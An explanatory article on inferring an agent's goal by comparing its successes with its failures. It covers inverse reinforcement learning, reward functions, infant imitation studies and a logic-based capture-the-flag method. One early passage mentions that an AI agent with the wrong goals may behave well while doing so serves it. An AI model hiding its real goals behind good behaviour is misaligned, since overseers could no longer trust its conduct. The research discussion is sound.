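# Inferring an agent's goal from its successes and failures, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

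## Goals, episodes and reasoning back from behaviour

Goal inference means watching what an agent does to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists study how people infer each other's goals, and computer scientists write programs that do the same, for instance so that a robot can learn a chore from a demonstration. When the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, whatever is present in the successes but missing from the failures may be what it wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a larger body of work, instead assumes something about how the agent chooses, usually that it chooses well, and looks for preferences that would explain its choices.

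Goals are worth inferring because they help predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon. That person will probably follow a training plan, eat well and turn up at the starting line. If the runner also wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps, they will start stretching. Habits do not adjust like this, so psychologists test for a goal by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it had a goal.

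The same question comes up in AI safety, where developers want to know what a system is pursuing as well as how it behaved in a test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, identify two problems with judging goals by behaviour alone. An agent that keeps failing at something may want it but lack the ability, and an agent with the wrong goals may behave well while doing so is useful to it.

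### Why copying is not enough

An observer who only wants to reproduce a skill might copy the behaviour without inferring the goal behind it. Roboticists call the automated version behaviour cloning. They record what a demonstrator did in each situation, then fit a function that outputs the same action in the same situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. The cloned driver has learned to turn right at a particular junction, and it can go wrong at a junction the expert never visited. If the robot instead learns what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route.

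The textbook also warns that imitation may work poorly when the expert is inconsistent or not very good. Failure is the extreme case, because an agent that perfectly copies a failed attempt will also fail.

Toddlers seem able to infer a goal from failed attempts alone. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an unfamiliar toy. One toy was a dumbbell that came apart under a firm pull. The adult pulled three times, and each time a hand slipped off the end. Meltzoff used five toys and ten children per group. Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for children who had seen the adult succeed. In the control groups, where the adult showed neither the act nor an attempt at it, the rate was about one in five.

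The children could copy movements literally when the adult did not appear to be trying to do anything. In one control group the adult handled the toys in arbitrary ways, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, and nine of the ten children reproduced at least one of these movements. A second experiment compared a person with a mechanical device whose pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off just as the person's hands had. 60% of the children pulled the toy apart after seeing the person fail, compared with 10% after seeing the machine fail.

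Other psychologists doubted that the children were reading intentions. The look of a toy in two halves might prompt a child to pull it apart without any thought about the adult. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' behavioral reenactment of "failed attempts"*, added conditions that drew attention to what the objects could do and to which parts sat close together. When they counted only each infant's first action, infants who had watched a full demonstration produced more of the intended acts than those who had watched a failed attempt. This suggests that infants learn less from a failed attempt than Meltzoff's near-equal totals imply. His machine comparison does count against the simplest version of the objection, since the toy was identical and the movements nearly so. On either account, copying cannot explain why children who saw only failed attempts pulled the dumbbell apart,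 because they had never seen it done.

### Three visits to a cupboard

Suppose an observer watches a person in a kitchen on three occasions. In the success, the person goes to a cupboard, opens the door and takes a tin. In the late failure, the person goes to the cupboard and opens the door but cannot reach the tin. In the early failure, the person goes to the cupboard but the door is stuck.

Computer scientists describe such scenes in terms of states, actions and episodes. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the person is standing, whether the door is open and whether the tin is in his hand. An *action* is what he does next. An *episode*, also called a trajectory or trace, is one run from start to end, written as a sequence of states and actions. The successful episode has four states: away from the cupboard, at the cupboard with the door shut, at the cupboard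 with the door open, and holding the tin. The three actions between them are walking, pulling the door and grasping the tin.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. Unlike an episode, which records what happened once, a policy also covers situations that never came up, such as finding the tin already out on the table.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, packs the whole problem into one object. In the version that Gammelli and colleagues give, it has five parts:

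- the set of possible states
- the set of possible actions
- the transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a *reward function*, R(s, a), which attaches a number to taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later

The agent's task is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. So if a stuck door stays stuck however often the person pulls, "stuck" has to be part of the state, but if every pull has the same independent chance of working, that chance can go into the transition probabilities instead.

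### A goal is a condition, a reward function is a ranking

In the simplest sense, a goal is a condition that a state either meets or doesn't. Abel and Ho note that classical planning, the older, logic-based branch of AI, usually treats goals this way. Arghal and colleagues do much the same when they score a language model navigating a grid. An episode succeeds if it ends on the goal square and fails if the agent runs out of steps first. If the goal in the kitchen is to be holding the tin, the success meets it and the two failures don't, but the condition doesn't rank one failure above the other.

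A reward function assigns numbers to everything that happens, including the steps along the way, so it also ranks the ways of falling short. Under each of the three reward functions below, the person would go to the cupboard for a tin within reach. The numbers are undiscounted totals for the episode.

| Reward function | Success | Late failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the tin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
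| 10 for the tin, 3 for opening the door | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 for the tin, −3 for opening the door | 7 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, the two failures are equally bad. In the second, opening the door but not getting the tin is better than never getting the door open, perhaps because the cupboard also needed airing. In the third, it is worse. The three people behave identically whenever they know the tin is within reach. If they knew in advance that it was out of reach, the second would still open the door and the third would leave it shut.

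Turning a condition into a reward function requires decisions that the condition leaves open. In an exercise from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone must reach a goal cell before its fuel runs out. It receives a penalty of 1 for every time step it spends anywhere else, and a further 100 if it is not at the goal when time is up. The condition was only "be at the goal cell". The step penalty adds a preference for speed, and the penalty of 100 sets how bad a crash is compared with a delay.

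The individual reward numbers have no meaning on their own, since doubling every entry in the table would not change what the person does. Abel and Ho therefore treat reward as a kind of notation for preferences between ways of behaving.

This notation cannot express every goal, despite a well-known conjecture, the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no standard reward function can express, because such a function depends only on the present situation and not on earlier ones.

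Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function over a given set of states. For example, someone walks through two rooms and should leave both lights on or both lights off. Each room has a fixed reward for "on" and a fixed reward for "off". The total for on-on plus the total for off-off contains the same four rewards as the total for on-off plus the total for off-on. The two sums are therefore equal, and the two matching choices cannot both earn more than the two mismatched ones. A reward function can express this goal if the state in the second room records what happened in the first. Wanting a tin raises no such difficulty, but an observer who searches only among reward functions has ruled out some goals before looking at any behaviour, and the observer's choice of states determines which ones.

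### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The *forward problem* goes from goal to behaviour. The task is to find a good policy given the MDP, including its reward function. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end. When the cupboard door is open and the tin is within reach, the best action is to take the tin. An open door therefore has value, so when the door is shut, the best action is to pull it open. Standing at the cupboard then has value too, so from across the room the best action is to walk over.

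The *inverse problem* is to find the goal or reward function behind given episodes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. Both inverse problems are ill-posed, meaning that more than one answer fits the data. In their example, a woman walking down the street stops and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. A degenerate reward function that is zero everywhere fits any episode, because it makes all behaviour equally good and therefore optimal.

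The success in the kitchen is ambiguous in the same way. The person ended up holding the tin, so perhaps that was his goal. But he also opened the door, and perhaps he wanted it open and took the tin as an afterthought. Or perhaps he only wanted to be at the cupboard. All three conditions came true in the episode, and the sequence of states alone doesn't show which one was the goal.

An observer who sees the person continue after reaching the cupboard can sensibly infer that he wanted more than to be there. This inference depends on the observer already believing that people stop making an effort once they have what they want.

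People routinely use such beliefs. Baker and colleagues asked 16 adults to watch a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and to rate how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. The ratings for A and B stayed close together while the path was about the shortest route to both, and diverged when the dot turned. In another version, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall anyway, people rated B less likely before any turn, because they were comparing the dot's path with the short cut it could have taken.

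Assuming that agents waste no effort can also mislead an observer. In some of their grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing and earned no reward. The language model still picked it up in 17% of episodes, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as distraction, but an observer who saw only the episodes and assumed that every detour has a purpose could easily conclude that the agent wanted the key.

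There are two broad strategies for narrowing the list of candidate goals. The first is to collect episodes labelled as successes or failures and look for conditions that hold in the successes but not in the failures. The second is to assume a model of how the agent chooses and fit a reward function to its choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this second problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the approach for tasks like driving, where the driver balances several aims and would struggle to write down how much each one counts.

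## What counts as a failed attempt

A failed attempt is an episode in which the agent pursued a goal and did not reach it. An observer can easily see whether the agent reached a particular goal, but it is harder to tell whether the agent was pursuing it. For example, someone who opens a kitchen cupboard and walks away without a tin may not have wanted one, so he may not have failed at anything.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping trip to distinguish two kinds of mismatch. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he can correct it by changing the word.

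Inferring a goal from behaviour is like working out a man's shopping list from a detective's record of what he bought. Even if the record is accurate, the detective can be wrong about what the man wanted, because the record differs from the list wherever the man made a mistake.

Anscombe noticed that a man's shopping list can differ from what he buys without any mistake in the shopping. If he lists tackle for catching sharks and can't find it in Oxford, the mistake is in the list. He may also change his mind in the shop. Coming home without the tackle is a failed attempt, and so is buying margarine when the list says butter, because in both cases he set out to get something and didn't get it. Buying something else after a change of mind does not count as a failed attempt.

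### Episodes that resemble failed attempts

In an accident, something happens that the agent was not trying to bring about. If the person's sleeve catches a jar and the jar breaks, the broken jar is neither a success nor a failure at jar-breaking, because he never attempted to break it. Accidents are harder to classify when they happen during an attempt. Suppose his sleeve knocks the tin itself to the back of the shelf, where he can't reach it. He has failed to get the tin, and an observer who treats the whole episode as an accident will miss good evidence that he wanted it.

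An unwilling agent could reach the goal but doesn't pursue it. Its movements can be much the same as those of an agent that tries and fails, so an observer has to tell the two apart by what else the agent could have done. *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* uses this contrast. A geometric shape moves up and down a barrier and then knocks into it repeatedly, as if trying to force its way through. In the control condition, the shape moves the same way but the barrier has an opening, which the experimenters meant to show that the shape could get through and chose not to. But an agent that hadn't noticed the opening would also move this way, and its failure would look like unwillingness.

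Someone who changes his mind pursues a goal but drops it before reaching it. For example, he might open the cupboard to get a tin, remember that dinner is nearly ready and shut the door again. If he instead shuts it because the tin is too high, most people would say that he failed and then gave up. But if he never reaches for the tin, the states and actions are identical in both cases, so an observer would have to know why he stopped to tell them apart.

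In a clumsy success, the person reaches the goal by a poor route, such as getting the tin but knocking over a glass on the way. Whether this counts as a success depends on how fully the observer states the goal. If the person wanted to get the tin without waking the baby, and the falling glass woke the baby, the attempt failed.

Where an episode begins and ends also affects what counts as a failed attempt. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), an adult walked a toy dog up to the locked door of a cardboard house, made it nudge the door twice and back away, and then had it leap down the chimney. The dog got in, so the episode was a success, but it contained a failed attempt at the door. Other infants saw the dog go through the same motions in front of an open door and still take the chimney. When the infants had their own turn, the door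 was always open. Of the 16 who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen it locked out. The infants seem to have treated using the chimney as part of the goal when the adult could have used the door, and otherwise as a way around the locked door. The difference came mainly from the second of two trials and was not significant on the first.

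A negative demonstration is an episode that someone produces on purpose to show what not to do. For example, a driving instructor might let the clutch out too fast so that the learner can feel the car stall. When it stalls, the instructor has done what he meant to do. Some of the robot data that researchers describe as failures consists of negative demonstrations.

Staged failures are the hard case here, and the best-known experiment on failed attempts consists entirely of them. Meltzoff points out in a footnote that the adult who kept losing his grip on the dumbbell was only pretending to try to pull it apart. With another toy, the adult pretended to try to hang a loop on a prong, dropping it too far to the left, then too far to the right, then too low. Strictly speaking, none of the children saw a failed attempt. This doesn't undermine an experiment about how children interpret what they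 see, but it would matter a great deal to a method that treats an agent's misses as evidence of its abilities, because the adult missed on purpose.

### Where success labels come from

Comparing successes with failures requires first labeling each episode as one or the other. The label can come from a rule, an outside judge or the agent's reaction.

Researchers can define success with a rule set in advance. Meltzoff counted the dumbbell as a success if the child pulled it apart within 20 seconds of touching it. Rules like this are easy to apply consistently, and two people scoring 50 of his trials disagreed about the intended act only once. But whoever writes the rule also decides what the goal was. For one toy, a box with a buzzer, the intended act was to press the button with a small stick. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, some infants heard the buzzer while a screen hid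 how the adult set it off, and a few of them later pressed the button with a finger. The researchers coded these presses separately and did not count them as the intended act, though they were successes if the goal was to make the box buzz.

An outside judge can handle cases that no rule covers. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* describes a check of this kind, in which ten adults watched an animation of one character helping another try to get up a hill. Eight wrote that the two had failed to reach the top, while the other two described only the helping. But a judge must already have some idea of the goal to recognise failure, so using the judge's labels to infer the goal risks circularity.

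The agent's reaction avoids this difficulty, because the observer can notice it without knowing what the agent wants. An agent may try again or show frustration after failing, and will often stop after succeeding. According to *A construct divided*, a review of research on helping, even 8-month-olds expect a person to show positive emotion after completing a goal. Meltzoff cites evidence that three-year-olds know that people who get what they want are happy and stop searching, while people who don't are sad and keep looking.

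None of these signs is reliable on its own. Agents stop when they get what they want or when they give up, and they repeat both actions that failed and actions they enjoyed. In Meltzoff's study, the adult performed every act three times, whether he pulled the dumbbell apart or lost his grip on it, so children could not tell failures from successes by counting repetitions. He also kept his face and voice free of any sign of failure, so children could identify a failure only by how the effort itself looked.

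Some philosophers have treated satisfaction as part of what makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another. In *Success Semantics* (1990), Jamie Whyte developed an idea of Frank Ramsey's about beliefs. He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will fulfil the desire behind the action. For example, a thirsty person who believes that a bottle contains water will drink from it, and drinking will quench his thirst if the bottle does contain water.

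This defines truth in terms of fulfilled desires, so Whyte also needed to explain what fulfils a desire. In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), he argued that a desire is for whatever normally satisfies it, where satisfying a desire means making it go away and reinforcing the behaviour that led to that result. On this view, if getting a tin normally ends the person's rummaging and makes him more likely to go to the same cupboard next time, then he wanted the tin.

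Whyte's account depends on the word "normally." Bertrand Russell had earlier identified what a person wants with whatever ends the wanting. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, Russell's theory implies that he wanted the punch. Whyte can reply that punches don't normally satisfy hunger and don't reinforce the search for more punches. But an observer can't tell what is normal from a single episode. Someone who watches the person leave the kitchen once, without the tin, can't tell whether he wanted to leave or had lost hope.

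### Eighteen-month-olds and five toys

Psychologists have tested whether children can recognise a failed attempt before they can talk about one. Meltzoff's five toys were a dumbbell, a box with a button and a stick to press it, a loop that fitted over a prong, a string of beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg. In the failed attempts, the stick came down beside the button, the beads caught the rim of the cylinder and fell outside, and the square landed tilted beside the peg.

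There were two control groups because the toys might prompt the intended act for two reasons. Children in the baseline group received the toys without a demonstration, which showed how often 18-month-olds would find the act unaided. Children in the other group watched an adult handle the toys arbitrarily for as long as the demonstrations lasted, which showed whether seeing an adult touch the toys was enough to prompt the act. The table gives the number of children, out of ten in each group, who performed the intended act.

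| Toy | Baseline | Other handling | Failed attempt | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Box and stick | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Loop and prong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Beads and cylinder | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Square and peg | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Children had trouble with the square whether or not they had seen it done, which Meltzoff attributed to their limited dexterity. In each demonstration group, eight of the ten children performed the intended act with the first toy they saw, compared with five of the 20 controls, so they did not need practice at the game. Children who had seen only failures took an average of 5.1 seconds to perform an act, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by those who had seen it completed. Meltzoff judged from the videotapes that the children who saw failures did not find the intended acts by trial and error.

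In the experiment with the mechanical device, 30 children watched a person and 30 watched the machine. As the machine's pincers slipped off the dumbbell, a spring closed them, much as fingers close. Few of the children who watched the machine went on to pull the dumbbell apart. Boredom or fear probably doesn't explain this, because children in both groups watched the display for more than 98% of the time, and none of them fussed or turned to a parent.

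### The objection from the toys themselves

Huang and colleagues argued that Meltzoff's controls left two explanations open. In *emulation learning*, an infant learns what objects can do, their *affordances*, by watching what happens to them, without having to work out what the adult wants. In *stimulus enhancement*, the adult's movements draw the infant's attention to the relevant parts. In the failed attempts, the beads touched the rim of the cylinder, whereas in Meltzoff's control they dropped to the table about 10 centimetres away. Seeing the beads touch the cylinder might be enough to make a toddler put them in.

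The researchers tested these explanations in two experiments in London with replicas of the five toys. Each involved 40 infants in groups of ten, averaging 19 months old in one experiment and 17 months in the other. In the emulation condition, the experimenter showed the infant a toy, performed the act behind a piece of cardboard and then revealed the result. With the box, the infant only heard the buzzer. The second experiment added a closeness condition, in which the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell starts in one piece, so he just held it still.

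They also recorded what each infant did first, reasoning that an infant who had learned the act by watching should perform it straight away. The percentages below are the average share of toys with which infants performed the intended act.

| Condition | 19 months, within 20 s | 19 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 s | 17 months, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
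| Failed attempt | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and result only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not run | not run | 48% | 28% |
| Other handling | 25% | 12% | not run | not run |

Infants who saw a failed attempt did not do significantly better in either experiment than infants who saw only the start and the result, or the parts held close together. Their first action was usually something else, which the researchers thought might be exploration. They rarely copied the misses. Huang and colleagues asked why, since the adult had presumably meant to make those movements too, and nothing in the display proved that a miss was accidental. They suggested that infants perform the actions that objects are suited to, regardless of what the adult intends.

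This is a good objection, but the data are too weak to support the conclusion. With ten infants per group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two conditions have the same effect. Among the 19-month-olds, seeing the failed attempts led to significantly more intended acts than seeing the other handling. Seeing the start and the result did not, although the rates were close, at 54% for the failed attempts and 48% for the start and result.

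Similar rates can also come from different kinds of learning. The infants who saw the start and the result had in effect been shown the answer, the beads inside the cylinder, while those who watched a failed attempt had not. At 19 months, infants who saw only the start and the result began by touching a part the adult had not handled with 34% of toys, compared with 6% after a failed attempt. An adult who holds a loop just in front of a prong for ten seconds might also look as if she means to hang it there. The researchers showed each pose only once so that it would look less like repeated trying, but they acknowledged that bringing the parts together could have revealed what the toys were for.

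Meltzoff's comparison with the machine is still the strongest reply, but he ran it only with the dumbbell, which closeness can't explain anyway because its parts start out joined. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out closeness as an explanation for the results with the beads, the loop, the square and the stick.

Whichever explanation is right, the toys narrowed the options. A loop and a prong suggest very few things that an adult could be trying to do, so a toddler who infers the adult's goal is choosing among a few possibilities set largely by the objects. With less suggestive objects, the child might have learned very little from the same failed movements.

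### What later studies found

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, had already repeated the experiment with a younger group added. Their 18-month-olds performed the intended act in 72% of cases after a failed attempt and 84% after a full demonstration, close to Meltzoff's result. The 12-month-olds seldom completed the failed acts. Infants of both ages did worse after seeing only the result than after a full demonstration, and Huang and colleagues report that they also did worse than after a failed attempt. This looks like evidence against emulation, but Huang and colleagues replied that infants who saw only the result had never seen the toys in their starting state, so they had less chance to work out what had changed.

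Schwier and colleagues mention another successful replication with 15-month-olds. They don't think the younger infants' poor results show that those infants have no grasp of goals. To pass Meltzoff's test, an infant has to imagine a result that never happened and then produce it. An infant might see that the adult wants something but be unable to imagine the result or produce it.

The London rates of 54% and 44% after failed attempts are well below Meltzoff's 80%, though the rates after full demonstrations are similar. Huang and colleagues suspected that their scoring lowered the rates, because it sorted each action into one category and may have put some near misses in other categories. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, Pace found a sharper drop, with children of 18 and 24 months not often completing failed acts they had watched on a screen. A video shows the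 toys moving and touching just as a live demonstration does, so this result counts slightly against the view that movement and closeness are sufficient. But toddlers tend to learn less from screens in general. The children who did better also tended to share more attention with the experimenter while watching.

### Unable, unwilling and out of reach

Infants may recognise a failed attempt before they can complete the act themselves. Behne and colleagues (2005) compared an adult who tried to hand over a toy and dropped it with an adult who teased the infant with the toy or kept it to play with. The infant ended up without the toy either way. *Infants' goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions* (Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues, 2014) reports that in this study, infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reached, looked away or banged the table more when the adult was unwilling than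 when she was unable. Later work extended the finding to 6-month-olds. The infants did not have to imagine a new use for an object, so affordances are a weak rival explanation. But the two adults behaved differently, so infants may simply find teasing annoying without understanding that the clumsy adult was trying to help.

Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, tested whether infants understand failed reaches by measuring how long they looked, since infants look longer at things they don't expect. Infants repeatedly watched a man reach in an arc over a barrier for a ball, until they lost interest. Some saw him get the ball, and others saw him miss it. Then the barrier disappeared, and he took the ball either by reaching straight for it or by making the same arc, which was now unnecessary. An infant who thinks the man wants the ball should find the arc odd.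 Infants of 8, 10 and 12 months all looked longer at the arc after seeing successful reaches, but only the 10- and 12-month-olds did after seeing failed ones.

Other researchers now use failed reaches as a tool. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), 9-month-olds watched a film in which one hand had lined up three blocks and was reaching for a fourth when another hand stopped it. For the comparison group, the researchers edited out the fourth block, so the second hand blocked the same movement but there was no sign of a goal for it to thwart.

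Looking times show how infants interpret an action after it has ended, while Brandone and colleagues used eye tracking to test whether infants also predict where a failing hand is going. Groups of 13 to 15 infants saw a man reach for a ball ten times, either getting it or stopping about two centimetres short of it on the screen. Adults tended to look ahead to the ball from the first reach, but no group of infants did. From the second reach on, the 10-month-olds looked ahead to the ball even though the man had missed it, while the 8-month-olds did so only if he had got it.

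The 10-month-olds and adults who saw failures looked at the ball less and less often, from 69% of the second to fourth trials to 33% of the last three. When the man succeeded, the figure stayed above 80%. Brandone and colleagues interpret this as viewers revising their expectations about the action and the man's goal. But viewers may equally have kept believing that he wanted the ball and learned that his hand would never reach it. Eye movements can't distinguish a change in belief about his goal from a change in belief about whether he would achieve it. The man also looked disappointed at the end of the failed clip and neutral at the end of the successful one, so the infants had a kind of success label as well as the movement.

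Looking ahead has been an unreliable measure in at least one other test. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed 160 two-year-olds a well-known sequence about false beliefs, and only about half looked to where the person was about to act. That test did not involve failed actions, though, and the looking times, which changed at the same age, support the reaching result.

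What changes between 8 and 10 months is less certain. The younger infants may have had too little experience of reaching round barriers themselves, but this doesn't easily explain why they could follow the same reach when it succeeded. Brandone and colleagues favour the idea that 10-month-olds have begun to see behaviour as coming from what a person wants. An 8-month-old may still need to see the hand close on the ball to know what the reach was for.

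## A logical method that compares models of success and failure

Sadilek and Kautz wrote a program that compares successes with failures. They outlined the idea in a short paper, *Modeling and Reasoning about Success, Failure, and Intent of Multi-Agent Activities* (2010), and worked it out in full in *Location-Based Reasoning about Complex Multi-Agent Behavior* (2012). They wrote rules describing what happens when players in a game succeed at something. The program then found which of these rules no longer held when players tried the same thing and failed. Sadilek and Kautz took those rules to be the players' goal, which is open to dispute.

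### A game of capture the flag

In capture the flag, each of two teams tries to enter the other's flag area. If a player enters enemy territory and an opponent tags him, he has to stand still until a teammate frees him with another tag or the game ends. Two teams of seven played four games, lasting between 4 and 15 minutes, on about 23 acres of the Rochester campus. Every player carried a GPS logger that recorded his position once a second, for a total of 42,154 readings.

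The GPS loggers were far too inaccurate to show a tag, which happens within a metre. Readings were typically off by 3 metres in the open and by more near tall buildings, sometimes by over 10 metres. The errors of different loggers were largely independent, since even the angle of the device in a player's pocket affected its readings. Players who seemed to be side by side could be 20 metres apart. Earlier researchers had corrected GPS data by assuming that people keep to roads and paths, but these players ran across open ground.

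Because a single moment was so ambiguous, the program had to use what happened before and after it. In one episode, a defender, G, ran up to two attackers, L and M, and all three seemed to be in the same spot. Tens of seconds later, M was still standing there, G was chasing L, and G's teammates were ignoring M. G had evidently captured M and failed to capture L, but nobody could have told this from the readings at the moment they met.

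Attempts to free a teammate can be just as hard to recognise. Suppose player A runs towards a teammate B, who is standing still, and then runs away. A may have freed B, or an opponent may have scared A off before he could. If nobody had captured B, A wasn't trying to free him.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Sadilek and Kautz started from first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. In this language, the rule that players free only their teammates is

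freeing(a, b, t) ⇒ ¬enemies(a, b)

In words, if a frees b at time t, then a and b are not enemies. The rule applies to every pair of players and every second of the game. Replacing the letters with two particular players and a particular second gives one *instance* of the rule, which logicians call a grounding.

Ordinary logic allows no exceptions. If a description of the game breaks one instance of one rule, it is simply impossible. That is too strict for a rule such as "a defender who meets an attacker captures him", which is often true but not always. Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in 2006, gives each rule a weight. As *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition* (2017), a survey of methods for detecting events in data, explains, breaking a weighted rule makes a description less probable without making it impossible. The formula is

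Pr(X = x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

Here x is a *possible world*, which assigns true or false to every basic statement about the game. The weight of rule i is wᵢ, and nᵢ(x) is the number of the rule's instances that are true in x. Z is the sum of the exponential terms for all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two worlds differ only in that one satisfies one more instance of a rule with weight w, that world is e^w times as probable as the other. For a statement that should hold with 80% probability, the survey gives a weight of 1.39, because e^1.39 is about 4 and 80% is four times 20%. A negative weight makes worlds that satisfy the rule less probable.

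A *soft* rule has a finite weight and allows exceptions. A *hard* rule has an infinite weight, so a world that breaks it has zero probability. To label the events in a game, the program searches for the most probable world given the GPS readings. Among the worlds that satisfy every hard rule, this is the one whose satisfied soft rules have the highest total weight.

The search takes a lot of computation because each letter in a rule multiplies the number of instances. A rule about two players and a time has 14 × 14 × 600, or 117,600, instances in a ten-minute game. Sadilek and Kautz reduced the computation by using software that adds instances only when they could affect the answer. Even their most complex model took less than an hour to train and test.

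### The seed theory

The method starts from a *seed theory*, a set of logical rules that describe successful actions. Sadilek and Kautz wrote eight hard rules (H1 to H8) and seven soft ones (S1 to S7) by hand, and the program learned the soft rules' weights from labelled games. The table paraphrases some of the rules.

| Rule | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | hard | Each GPS reading belongs to exactly one cell of ground, 3 metres square |
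| H2 | hard | To free a captured player, a free teammate must be in the same place, on enemy territory; the player is free a second later |
| H3 | hard | To capture a free player, a free opponent must be in the same place, on the opponent's own territory; the player is captured a second later |
| H5 | hard | At any time a player is either captured or free, but not both |
| H8 | hard | A captured player stays where he is |
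| S1 | soft | A player's cell is close to his GPS reading |
| S4 | soft | A player on home territory who meets a free opponent there probably captures him |
| S6 | soft | Captures are rare |

"In the same place" means in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. The program chooses the players' cells and labels the events at the same time, so it can place two players closer together than their readings suggest if a capture would better explain the rest of the game. Under H8, if M runs off after meeting G and no teammate has freed him, G can't have captured him. If M stands still for a minute, a capture becomes much more plausible.

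Sadilek and Kautz first tested this theory on successes alone. They trained it on three games and tested it on the fourth, using each game once as the test. The program found 11 of the 13 captures and reported no false ones. In the two it missed, the loggers had placed the players about 12 metres apart, too far for the program to bring them together. It also found 3 of the 5 freeings, again with no false reports. Some freed players hardly moved afterwards, perhaps because they were tired or already in a good position, and even people who knew the game found these cases hard to recognise.

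Simpler programs did much worse. One reported a capture whenever two opponents seemed close together on the right territory, and about 99% of its reports were false. Another tracked each player separately with a dynamic Bayesian network, a standard model for estimating a hidden state that changes over time. Only 16% of its reported captures were real. If two captured teammates were standing near each other, it could report that they had freed each other, because it did not check whether the rescuer was also a captive.

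The theory included H8 from the start, and the program later returned a version of it as the goal of capturing. The program could select H8 from among the rules, but it could not have generated H8 if Sadilek and Kautz had left it out.

### From a theory of success to a theory of failure

Algorithm 1 extends the seed theory to cover failures. Its inputs are the names of the activities (capturing and freeing), the seed theory, a set of successful examples and a set of failed ones. Each failed example is labelled failedCapturing or failedFreeing, so whoever prepared the examples had already decided that the player was attempting an activity, and which one.

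Sadilek and Kautz assume that a failed attempt resembles a success in most respects. They also conjecture that every failed attempt breaks at least one rule that holds for successes. If some kind of failure broke none of the hard rules, the algorithm would find no difference to report. It works in six steps:

1. The program replaces the names of activities with variables. The rule about freeing teammates becomes freeType(a, b, t) ⇒ ¬enemies(a, b), where freeType can stand for either freeing or failedFreeing. Logic with variables of this kind is called second-order.
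2. It fills the variables in again with every name they can stand for. The result contains all the original rules plus new copies, such as failedFreeing(a, b, t) ⇒ ¬enemies(a, b).
3. It finds the hard rules that the failed examples contradict, using Algorithm 2.
4. It removes them.
5. It learns the weights of the soft rules again, this time from successes and failures together.
6. It drops any soft rule whose weight has come out as zero or very close to it.

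The program then returns the extended theory and the rules it removed in step 4. The removed rules are the *difference set*, which Sadilek and Kautz label the "intended goals of the activities" in the algorithm.

The copying in step 2 also applies to the players' states. The extended theory adds two states to "captured" and "free". One, which can be called "nearly captured", is for a player who has escaped an attempted capture, and the other is for a player whose teammate has failed to free him. A nearly captured player can do anything a free player can, and a player whose teammate has failed to free him is as stuck as any other captive. The program learns these equivalences from the examples, through the copies of H5 that survive.

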